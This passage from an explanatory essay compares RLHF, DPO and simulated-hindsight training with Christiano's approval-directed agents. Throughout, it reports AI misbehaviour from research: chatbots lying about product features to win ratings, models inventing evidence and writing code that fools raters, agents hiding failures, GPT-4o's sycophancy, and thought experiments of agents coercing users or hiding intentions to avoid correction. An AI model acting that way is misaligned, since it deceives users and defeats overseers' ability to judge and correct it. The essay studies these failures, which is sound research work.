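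policy(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is concave in the probabilities, so this solution is the maximum.

In a simplified example, the carpet question has only three possible responses. The starting model writes A, a vague suggestion, with probability 0.7; B, a sensible method, with probability 0.2; and C, a careful method that raters like best, with probability 0.1. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74, which add up to 1.98. Dividing each weight by this total gives probabilities of about 0.35 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.37 for C.

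After perfect training, the model writes the best-rated response, C, 37% of the time and the worst nearly as often. An approval-directed agent with the same scores would write C every time. Under the training objective, always writing C earns a reward of 2 minus a drift penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30, compared with 0.40 for the untrained starting model and 0.68 for the best policy.

The result depends heavily on β:

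| | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 35% | 27% | 37% |
| β = 0.5 | 9% | 19% | 71% |
| β = 0.25 | 0.2% | 4% | 96% |

As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the approval-directed choice. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the penalty matters less where raters agree strongly. A response that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however small β is. With β at 1, a response that began a billion times less likely than another needs a score about 21 points higher to become equally likely.

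When β is 1, the trained model's odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. The starting model produces A 7 times as often as C, and raters favour C over A by about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model produces C slightly more often than A. The formula gives the raters' approval and the starting model's habits equal weight, whereas the 2014 rule gives the agent's habits no such weight.

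One could argue that the penalty fits the spirit of the proposal because it guards against answers that exploit human gullibility, which also worried Christiano. William_S showed that reinforcement learning on an overseer's approval, with unlimited computation and no penalty, ends up at the top-rated answer, but warned that developers might want to limit how far the model moves from its human demonstrators. In the discussion, Wei Dai argued that a long enough training run would eventually find an answer that fools the overseer and then make that answer more likely. He suggested replacing maximization with quantilization, which means choosing at random from the best-rated fraction of the answers that a trusted source might give. The drift penalty is a similar safeguard. Its main drawback is that the model's choice no longer depends on approval alone.

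The starting model's influence may be large in practice. Christiano wrote in 2023 that imitating good examples works nearly as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT would probably have had much the same impact if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues. A commenter disagreed, saying that RLHF was about the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred models trained with reinforcement learning to models trained only on demonstrations. This result doesn't show how much of a finished assistant's behaviour comes from approval, and the formula suggests that the amount varies from prompt to prompt.

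### Training without a separate reward model

The formula for the best policy also lets engineers do without a reward model. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(y) = β log(policy(y) / start(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, puts these differences into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy itself to fit the raters' choices. In the carpet example, C has become 3.73 times as likely as it was, and A about half as likely. The logarithms of these two ratios differ by 2, the same as the gap between the scores of C and A.

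DPO has the same best policy as the InstructGPT objective, provided that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the comparisons cover all the responses. The 37% is therefore not specific to reinforcement learning. In practice, basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while reinforcement learning scores new responses that the policy writes during training. DPO also produces no separate component that predicts ratings. The prediction exists only as a ratio between two models' probabilities, which makes it harder to describe the model as consulting a prediction of approval.

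Both approaches remain in use, and the older recipe has changed little. EPFL's *ee 628 Lecture 05 Alignment* (2025) covers the Bradley-Terry reward model and then a policy that maximizes expected reward, much as Ouyang and colleagues did in 2022. Lambert writes that Bradley-Terry models still account for most preference tuning of language models. His *Lecture 2* lists reward models and reinforcement learning in the core pipeline alongside direct alignment (the family of methods that includes DPO), rejection sampling (scoring many responses and training the model further on the best ones), and reasoning training.

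The source of the comparisons has changed more than the mathematics. The RLHF Book has a section on direct alignment with synthetic preference data, which means comparisons made by AI systems. The formulas work the same way whoever makes the comparisons, so when an AI is the judge, the best policy reflects the AI's preferences. Christiano's overseer, by contrast, gave the final rating himself, though he could use as much AI help as he liked.

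## Judging an action before its consequences are known

Preference training looks most like Christiano's proposal on condition (a), that the overseer judges an action before seeing its consequences. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's responses didn't try any of the advice, and the reward model received only the text. Chat training meets this condition better than the 2017 experiments on robots and video games, where contractors watched a second or two of behaviour and so saw some of what each movement led to.

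### Foresight and hindsight judgements

A rater makes a foresight judgement before seeing an action's consequences, and a hindsight judgement after seeing them, either in the world or in a simulation. Many ratings mix the two, because an action has several consequences and the rater may have seen only some of them.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a sore knee, and a doctor reads the model's advice and rates it highly. This is a foresight judgement because the rating doesn't depend on whether this knee gets better, even though the doctor knows how similar advice worked for other patients.

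A rater who runs a program before scoring it judges the results he saw in hindsight, but he is still guessing how the program will handle the user's real data. The output of a pure calculation seems to be a property of the program's text rather than a consequence of running it, since a patient rater could trace every line by hand and get the same answer. That seems less true of a program that deletes files or sends emails. If the rater's score simply follows the test results, he is doing what a computer does in outcome-based RL.

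A user who clicks thumbs-up right after reading an answer knows only what it was like to read. If he asked for a joke, that is the consequence that matters, so the click is a hindsight judgement. If he asked which laptop to buy, he is predicting that the purchase will go well. A user who reports back after a week gives a hindsight judgement, but it may be inaccurate. If he asked how to treat a sore knee, for example, it may have healed by itself, and he can't know how he would have done with different advice.

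Liang and colleagues describe RLHF as relying mostly on immediate assessments of isolated interactions, so raters usually judge a response before its consequences are known. Developers probably chose this because waiting for real consequences is slow and deliberately exposing people to bad ones is hard to justify, rather than as a precaution.

### Silver and Sutton on prejudgement

In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that judging actions before their consequences are known is holding AI back. Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning, and Silver worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. They use the term "human prejudgement" for having an expert look at an agent's action and decide whether it is good, or pick the best of several, without measuring what the action does.

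Silver and Sutton argue that models have already learned much of what human data can teach them, and that useful human data has nearly run out in mathematics, coding and science. Further progress requires discoveries that people have not made. A rater's approval is a poor guide to these, because a rater who underestimates a strategy gives it a low reward, and training then makes that strategy rarer. Silver and Sutton conclude that judging actions before their consequences are known usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance.

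In Silver and Sutton's example, an agent trained on human reasoning and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by running experiments and changing their minds when the results surprised them. Silver and Sutton expect an agent that never tests its ideas against the world to become an echo chamber of existing knowledge.

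Silver and Sutton's remedy is "grounded" rewards, which come from measured effects. A health assistant could be rewarded on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor on exam results, and a system designing materials on tensile strength. People can also supply grounded rewards, by saying whether a cake tasted good or how tired they felt after exercise. So the user who reports back about his knee gives a grounded reward, but the doctor who approved the advice in advance does not. Silver and Sutton's criterion is whether the judgement comes before or after the consequences, and a person can make either kind.

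They see that training on a single measured signal would produce a poor general assistant, so they sketch a reward with two levels. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and computes a reward by selecting and combining signals. For someone who wants to get fit, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction is then used to adjust the network, so that a small amount of human feedback steers a large amount of learning from measurements.

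Silver and Sutton's evidence comes mostly from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, which in 2024 became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more. DeepSeek's January 2025 training method then succeeded at mathematics in ordinary language. But a program can check whether a chess game has been won or a formal proof is valid. Silver and Sutton don't report a comparison of rated and measured rewards on a task like health advice, so their argument for a ceiling on that sort of work is plausible but lacks a direct test.

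Christiano accepted a version of the ceiling in 2014. His example was a winning queen sacrifice that Arthur won't play. But he thought AI helpers could raise the ceiling, and an overseer can often recognize a good move that they would never have found. Silver and Sutton consider only the unaided expert, so their argument is stronger against chat training as companies have practised it than against Christiano's original proposal.

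Silver and Sutton also remark that RLHF avoided the need for value functions by using human experts instead. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from a situation or an action. Hugh's rating does much the same job in approval-direction, because he approves of a move when he expects good results from it. Silver and Sutton's account of RLHF fits Christiano's proposal well in this respect, though they count this use of experts as a defect.

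### Byrnes's reply

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. They also claim some safety benefits. An agent could notice that its behaviour is distressing people and change course, and its designers could gradually correct a bad reward function. Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), agrees that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience, but thinks their plan for steering it would fail.

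He objects that an agent can easily produce measured effects in ways nobody wanted. If the reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps, an agent could force the user to exercise under threat, drug him so that he sleeps, or attach his step counter to a paint shaker. An agent given five years to improve a user's Spanish could steal money for the project or bribe whoever runs the exam. Adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't help, because the agent could force him to give good feedback.

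Byrnes argues that the two-level reward fails for the same reason. If every available combination of signals would lead a capable agent to behave dangerously, a system for choosing among them can't prevent the danger. He accepts that designers can correct bad rewards by trial and error today, and expects this to keep working for some time. It stops working when an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for example by hiding its intentions.

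Byrnes admits that he doesn't have a solution either, and he is not defending chat training. He thinks that today's chat models are mostly decent because they imitate human text. He says that rewards covering only a short period, such as an hour of fitness, might reduce the danger, but only by sacrificing the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He also points out that some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind, in their work on a training method called MONA, treat strategies that people can't understand as a hazard to avoid, whereas Silver and Sutton hope to get more of them.

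Byrnes's reply is about agents much more capable than the ones that existed when he wrote it, and its examples are thought experiments. It shows that Silver and Sutton haven't said how their reward would rule out an agent threatening its user, but not that any particular system will do so. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would need an enormous amount of research.

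### Ratings that the answer itself can influence

Liang and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that foresight judgement trains models to mislead people. They first released their work in January 2025, and it appeared in the peer-reviewed Findings of ACL 2026 in July 2026.

Their theory compares two ways of estimating how well an AI's advice will turn out for the user. In simplified notation,

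foresight value = Σ b(s) U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is how well things go for the user in that state, given what she decides to do. After talking to the AI, she assigns s the probability b(s). The probability w(s) comes from a world model, a separate AI model that simulates what happens next. The AI's answer can change b, but it can't change w if the world model isn't given the conversation.

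A customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Buying one that has it is worth 1 to her, buying one that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The shop's only set lacks it. If the chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing, and the foresight value is 0. If the chatbot lies, she becomes 90% sure that the set is 8K and buys it, for a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training on her immediate rating therefore favours the lie. If the world model gives the set only a 10% chance of being 8K, the hindsight value of the lie is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and training on that value favours honesty.

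Liang and colleagues stress that this works even when the world model is inaccurate, because the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the world model's predictions. But the chatbot can still benefit from an existing error if it persuades the customer to buy. If the world model wrongly gave the set a 70% chance of being 8K, for example, the lie would have a hindsight value of 0.4 and would still score higher than the truth.

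They also prove a limit on how much a rater can misjudge by looking only some steps ahead. If future rewards shrink by a factor γ at each step, and each reward lies between 0 and 1, then a rater who sees N steps ahead misjudges the difference between two outcomes by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the total reward is at most 10. The error is at most 9 for a rater who sees nothing beyond the conversation, 3.1 for one who sees ten further steps, and 0.05 for one who sees fifty. The proof limits the error from stopping early, but not the error from simulating those steps badly.

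### Training chatbots with simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues used this idea to build a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They tested it on chatbots that advise shoppers, recommend restaurants or suggest online courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the features, so the user had to ask about them, and sometimes a feature was unspecified even for the chatbot.

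The training used Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, in place of people. It played the user, decided what to buy and compared pairs of conversations. In ordinary training, it compared them immediately after the decision. In RLHS, it first acted as the world model and simulated the outcome, such as whether the television met the user's requirement. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons and trained a smaller model on them, either with a reward model and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, or with DPO.

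They measured how satisfied the simulated user was, on a scale from −1 to 1, and how well the user actually did. This "true utility" is −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The results for Llama-2-7B as a shopping assistant were:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
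|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, but they did worse than if they had ignored it and bought nothing. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did. Liang and colleagues call this pattern of inventing or exaggerating good points and leaving out bad ones "positive illusion". Replacing the large world model with the small assistant's own model lowered performance only slightly, which supports their claim that the simulation needn't be very accurate. Even so, a true utility of 0.18 is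 far from the best possible score of 1.

They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, with 200 people recruited online. Half used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used the one trained with hindsight, spread over ten shopping scenarios. Each person asked questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement they had been given. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

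On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate rating, 3.74 for immediate training and 3.69 for hindsight training. After people learned the outcome, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for immediate training and 0.43 for hindsight training, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%. In an earlier version of the paper by Liang and colleagues, the chatbot with immediate training made false claims in eight scenarios and the one with hindsight training in none, though there were only ten scenarios. People's immediate ratings did not show which chatbot was misleading them.

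The training also seems to have affected behaviour outside shopping. On questions from HaluEval, a test of whether a model can spot made-up answers, Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after hindsight training. Guessing would score about 50%, since the questions are yes-or-no. The models are small and now old, and the tasks are simple, with a single fact settling whether the advice was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in many stages.

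Sutton might value simulated outcomes less than real ones. He has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In an interview described in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator and that synthetic data is "a big mistake".

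### Changing the rater or changing the world

An agent can get an undeserved good rating by misleading the rater, as the shopping chatbot did, or by rigging the result the rater will later see, as Byrnes's Spanish tutor does by bribing the examiner. Judging an action before its consequences are known offers little protection against misleading the rater, but it does protect against rigging the result. An overseer who reads a plan to bribe an examiner can reject it, and the agent then gains nothing even if the bribe would have worked. If the reward were simply the exam score, a successful bribe would earn a high reward.

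The argument for hindsight is therefore that training on immediate ratings can produce misleading answers, and the experiments of Liang and colleagues support it. The argument for foresight is that hindsight could encourage agents to rig results. Those experiments couldn't test this, since the chatbots could only talk, but the MONA experiments offer some evidence for it. In them, reward hacking returned when the overseer's approval came to depend on the outcomes an agent achieved.

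RLHS also keeps part of the protection that foresight gives. The evaluator sees the conversation as well as the simulated outcome, and could mark down an answer that succeeded through dishonesty. The chatbot gets no reward from real-world outcomes. In that sense the simulation helps the overseer predict, like the powerful computers and long thinking time that Christiano allowed his hypothetical Hugh. An agent trained this way could still learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation, which would matter more if it could do more than talk.

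Liang and colleagues' claim that foresight is to blame is harder to assess because their immediate raters not only judged early but also lacked the list of features that the chatbot had. Christiano's overseer was supposed to know everything the system knew. A rater with the list could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution before anybody bought a television, without simulating the purchase, but Liang and colleagues didn't test this. In the sore knee case, neither the doctor nor the model knows in advance whether the treatment will work for this patient, so waiting for the result gives the rater information that access to the model could not.

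## Approval on reflection and quick ratings

Condition (b) requires approval on reflection, which for early systems meant a few hours' thought per judgement. The people who rate chat responses spend far less time, so the question is whether their quick ratings match the ones they would give on reflection and, if not, how they differ.

### Who rates chat responses

Companies hired contractors to rate the first chat models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that about half of OpenAI's contractors came from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and about half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI had picked them partly because their judgements agreed with those of its own researchers. Companies often pay raters per example, which rewards speed, and Casper and colleagues suspected that some raters would hand the work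 to a chatbot. In 2023 there was no public research on how the wording of instructions affects raters' choices.

Users also supply ratings. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type in a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers. ChatGPT users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes people who give such feedback as often untrained, anonymous and willing to spend perhaps a minute on it.

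Christiano gave his overseer much more time and information. In *Approval directed agents*, the overseer, Hugh, has enough time and resources to understand the reasoning of the agent, Arthur, or consults other instances of himself who keep track of it. When the stakes are high, he sometimes makes Arthur ask the real Hugh even if Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur will also ask when it only thinks it knows. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* compares the overseer to a tax auditor. The agent must justify its actions in as much detail as the overseer wants, and the overseer thoroughly examines a random selection of these justifications and punishes any that seem subversive. *Concrete approval-directed agents* acknowledges that explaining an action may take longer than choosing it.

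The time raters need explains much of the difference. Ten thousand comparisons take 500 hours at three minutes each. At three hours each, they take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. Raters in preference training judge many responses quickly, while Christiano's overseer considers a few at length.

### Three minutes against no time limit

Quick ratings could still stand in for the ratings people would give on reflection if the two differed only by random error, because random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if quick ratings err consistently in one direction, training pushes the model that way.

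Wen and colleagues tested for this with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. They counted a story answer as correct if several people with no time limit had settled on it, which is a reasonable stand-in for approval on reflection. They checked the programs with a full set of tests, about 34 per problem.

They then trained the models with ordinary RLHF methods. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar answers. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

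Finally, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each story answer, with the story in front of them, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Raters earned more for correct judgements. The table gives their results before and after training:

| Setting | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
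| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the trained models more often, although the models were hardly any more correct. The story model learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

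Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later inspected the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The training software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. For around 87% of questions, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When they trained a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking was also absent when they kept the newer model but went back to the cut stories, though accuracy then stayed near chance.

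They reran only one of the three settings and none of the human studies. In the programming setting, the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen's team replied, in the version of the critique titled *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that cut-off text is common in popular training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters can't check long documents in limited time.

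The critique badly weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people, at least on the story questions, but it leaves the evidence on quick judgement mostly intact. Even before reinforcement learning, raters with three minutes disagreed with the untimed verdict on more than 40% of story answers, and random guessing would have produced 50% disagreement. The corrected run also supports Christiano's requirement that the overseer know what the system knows, because training produced correct answers when the evaluator could read the story.

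### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater with plenty of time can still go wrong if she sees only part of what the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Their rater compares two attempts at a task. She forms a belief about what happened in each from what she can see, and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief.

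In their example, an agent has to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards, and the rater sees only a log. If the installation fails, the agent can let the error message appear or suppress it. When the log shows no error, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose that a visible failure is worth −5 to her, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, she values it at −0.6, and training teaches the agent to hide its errors. Training favours showing them only if she puts that chance above 5/6, or about 83%. In simulations of this example, the trained agent's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted.

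Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to the rater than the policy that is truly best for her, and it makes her overestimate its results by more. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the agent corrects her underestimate but does the task worse, for instance by filling the log with detail she doesn't want. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both in a podcast interview (Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*) with a child told to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, and repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room while his parents are trying to watch television, so that they see him working, is overjustification.

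The main theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Under that assumption, if RLHF favours a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, the favoured policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the optimal one. The result extends to DPO. It doesn't require the agent to have any idea of what the rater believes, and Emmons stressed that trial and error is enough.

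However, a rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it would not overestimate it on average, even if she saw nothing. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but an overseer moves roughly towards it by thinking longer about what kind of agent could have produced a suspiciously clean log. They also tried a reward-learning method that accounts for the rater's limited view, and it found the best policy in three of four small tests where ordinary RLHF had failed. To use it, developers would have to know what raters believe about the things they can't see.

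Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested that overjustification might be welcome to someone worried about what an AI system is doing. Christiano accepts a similar drawback in his proposal, since the agent has to spend effort explaining itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

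OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' clicks can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company wrote that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

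In deciding whether to launch, OpenAI also had to choose between quick ratings and considered ones. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend significant time with each new model, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI went with the users and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good. These promises give considered judgement more weight in release decisions, though not necessarily in the training reward.

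This is a company's account of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI didn't say what its primary signal consisted of, or how much the thumbs data alone contributed. Still, OpenAI's account is stronger evidence about deployed systems than Wen and colleagues' study. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt that study but accept that production systems have learned to mislead people. They attribute this to training on feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from hired raters. One likely reason for the difference is that hired raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, while users who click thumbs-up may be rewarding compliments to themselves. Similarly, the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study rated the misleading chatbot highly until they learned what they had bought.

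### The bridge

An overseer who knows all the facts can still train an agent badly if he turns his judgement into a score in the wrong way. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano gives the example of a bridge that Arthur can drive across or avoid. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will.

Suppose Hugh gives the best action a score of 1 and every other action 0. If the bridge is sound, crossing is best; otherwise, the detour is. Arthur is 99% sure the bridge is sound, so it expects a score of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, and it crosses. It has taken a 1% risk of death to save a few minutes, a gamble Hugh would never have approved of.

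Now suppose Hugh gives a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a collapse 0. Crossing still has an expected score of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour, as it would for any detour score above 0.99. Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to judge the choice by what Arthur knew, rating crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking.

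Pairwise comparisons reproduce the first scoring scheme. A rater who knows the state of the bridge prefers crossing in 99 cases out of 100. The reward model's input doesn't include the state of the bridge, so it gets the same two options each time and learns that crossing wins 99% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives crossing a lead of ln 99, or about 4.6 points. The case in which the car falls into the river counts as one loss, the same as if crossing had lost because the route was slightly duller.

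Comparisons don't record graded scores like Hugh's, though they could still give some information about how much better one option is if raters wavered between nearly equal options, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If the rater tossed a coin whenever the bridge was sound, crossing would win 49.5% of comparisons and the detour would come out just ahead. But most people reliably notice a delay and dislike it, so they would usually prefer crossing when the bridge was sound. Christiano's other remedy does work with comparisons, because a rater who asks which choice was wiser given a 1% risk picks the detour every time.

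The same problem affects how chat models express uncertainty. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and the model is 90% sure that it is. One response says yes, and another says that it probably is but that the user should check with a pharmacist. A rater who looks up the truth prefers the plain yes when it is right, because it is shorter and clearer, and the cautious answer when the yes is wrong. The plain yes then scores ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than the cautious answer, whether a mistake would cause a mild headache or a week in hospital. If a correct yes scored 1, the cautious answer 0.95 and a wrong yes 0, the cautious answer would score higher on average, at 0.95 against 0.90.

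A rater who doesn't look up the truth may do worse still. Casper and colleagues point out that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can get them better ratings. The plain yes would then win some comparisons it ought to lose. Developers can tell raters to mark down unjustified confidence, which amounts to Christiano's remedy of judging the choice by the agent's evidence. But the rater has to know how sure the model was, and the response may not show it.

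### Help for the rater

More time doesn't solve the problem by itself. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They class mistakes from haste or carelessness as tractable within RLHF, but people's inability to judge difficult work as fundamental, meaning that a method that overcame it would no longer be RLHF. If so, a developer who fully met condition (b) on hard tasks would have replaced preference training with something else.

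Christiano proposed giving the operator AI helpers. Researchers have since tried having models break a task into parts, write test cases, criticize an answer, or argue opposite sides in front of a judge. In 2024 Wen and colleagues wrote that most of this work had not tested the helpers on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had spotted faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's wrong answers.

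The newer results are encouraging about giving evaluators more information, but are weaker evidence about helping people judge. Liang and colleagues improved their chatbot by letting the evaluator see a simulated outcome, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll improved theirs by letting the reward model read the story and switching to a better model. Neither experiment tested what Christiano called efficacy, because the evaluator during training was an AI model in both, not a person judging with AI helpers.

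### Did chat models fail gracefully?

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully, so that a superficial overseer would get a half-hearted agent and soon notice the problem. In a later post on Arbital, he argued that agents of this general type are robust to some errors because even a very vague understanding of people is enough to rule out the worst actions, such as killing them.

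One can read the record of chat training as a refutation of Christiano's view. Many ratings were superficial, but the models were not half-hearted. GPT-4o flattered people energetically, and Wen and colleagues' models, whatever the cause, became better at defending wrong answers. Christiano allowed an exception only where someone deliberately approved of hiding things, and nobody did. In Lang and colleagues' theory nobody has to, because a model that hides a failure earns approval from a rater who would object if she knew.

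On the other reading, these failures show only what happens without reflection. The raters had minutes rather than the hours Christiano wanted, few had help, and some lacked the information they needed to judge. When people did spend more time, as OpenAI's testers did, some sensed that something was wrong. The failure was also fairly graceful once the model was public. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday.

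The second reading is a good defence of the proposal as a whole, but not of the claim about graceful failure, which Christiano made about an overseer who doesn't reflect. He said that an agent with such an overseer probably wouldn't be actively malicious, and that part of the claim holds up, because a flattering model that its makers can withdraw within days is not malicious in his sense. His expectation that people would soon notice the problem holds up less well. Millions of users can spot gushing praise, but flaws in a program that passes every test its reader thinks to write may go unnoticed for a long time.

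A defender could also reply that the claim was about agents that choose actions by predicting approval, so the GPT-4o episode counts against it only if chat models choose that way.

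## Choosing by predicted approval and being trained by it

A chat model chooses by predicting approval only if an estimate of a person's rating helps determine what it writes. This is condition (c), and preference training doesn't guarantee it. Raters' choices shape a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but training doesn't require those weights to represent a rater.

### Consulting the overseer and having good habits

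Suppose two assistants work for the same antiques dealer. When a customer asks for a discount, the first predicts what the dealer would say and acts on that. The second has spent years hearing him praise some discounts and complain about others, and she now gives regulars 10% and strangers nothing without thinking about him. On most days the two behave alike. Then the dealer mentions that he needs cash by Friday. The first assistant starts offering large discounts that morning because she now expects him to approve of them. The second carries on as before until he has complained often enough to change her habits.

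The 2014 rule describes an assistant that chooses its responses by predicting how much raters will approve of them. Reinforcement learning on ratings could produce that assistant or one that makes no such prediction, because the reward depends on the response and not on how the model arrived at it. Two networks that give the same answers throughout training earn the same reward, even if only one of them predicts what raters think.

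In the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model scores responses during training and is not used afterwards. When a user later asks about a wine stain, the policy writes the answer by itself. Any prediction of approval would have to happen inside the policy, and the policy's behaviour alone is poor evidence that it does. A model that agrees too readily may be predicting what would please the user, or it may have learned a habit of agreeing.

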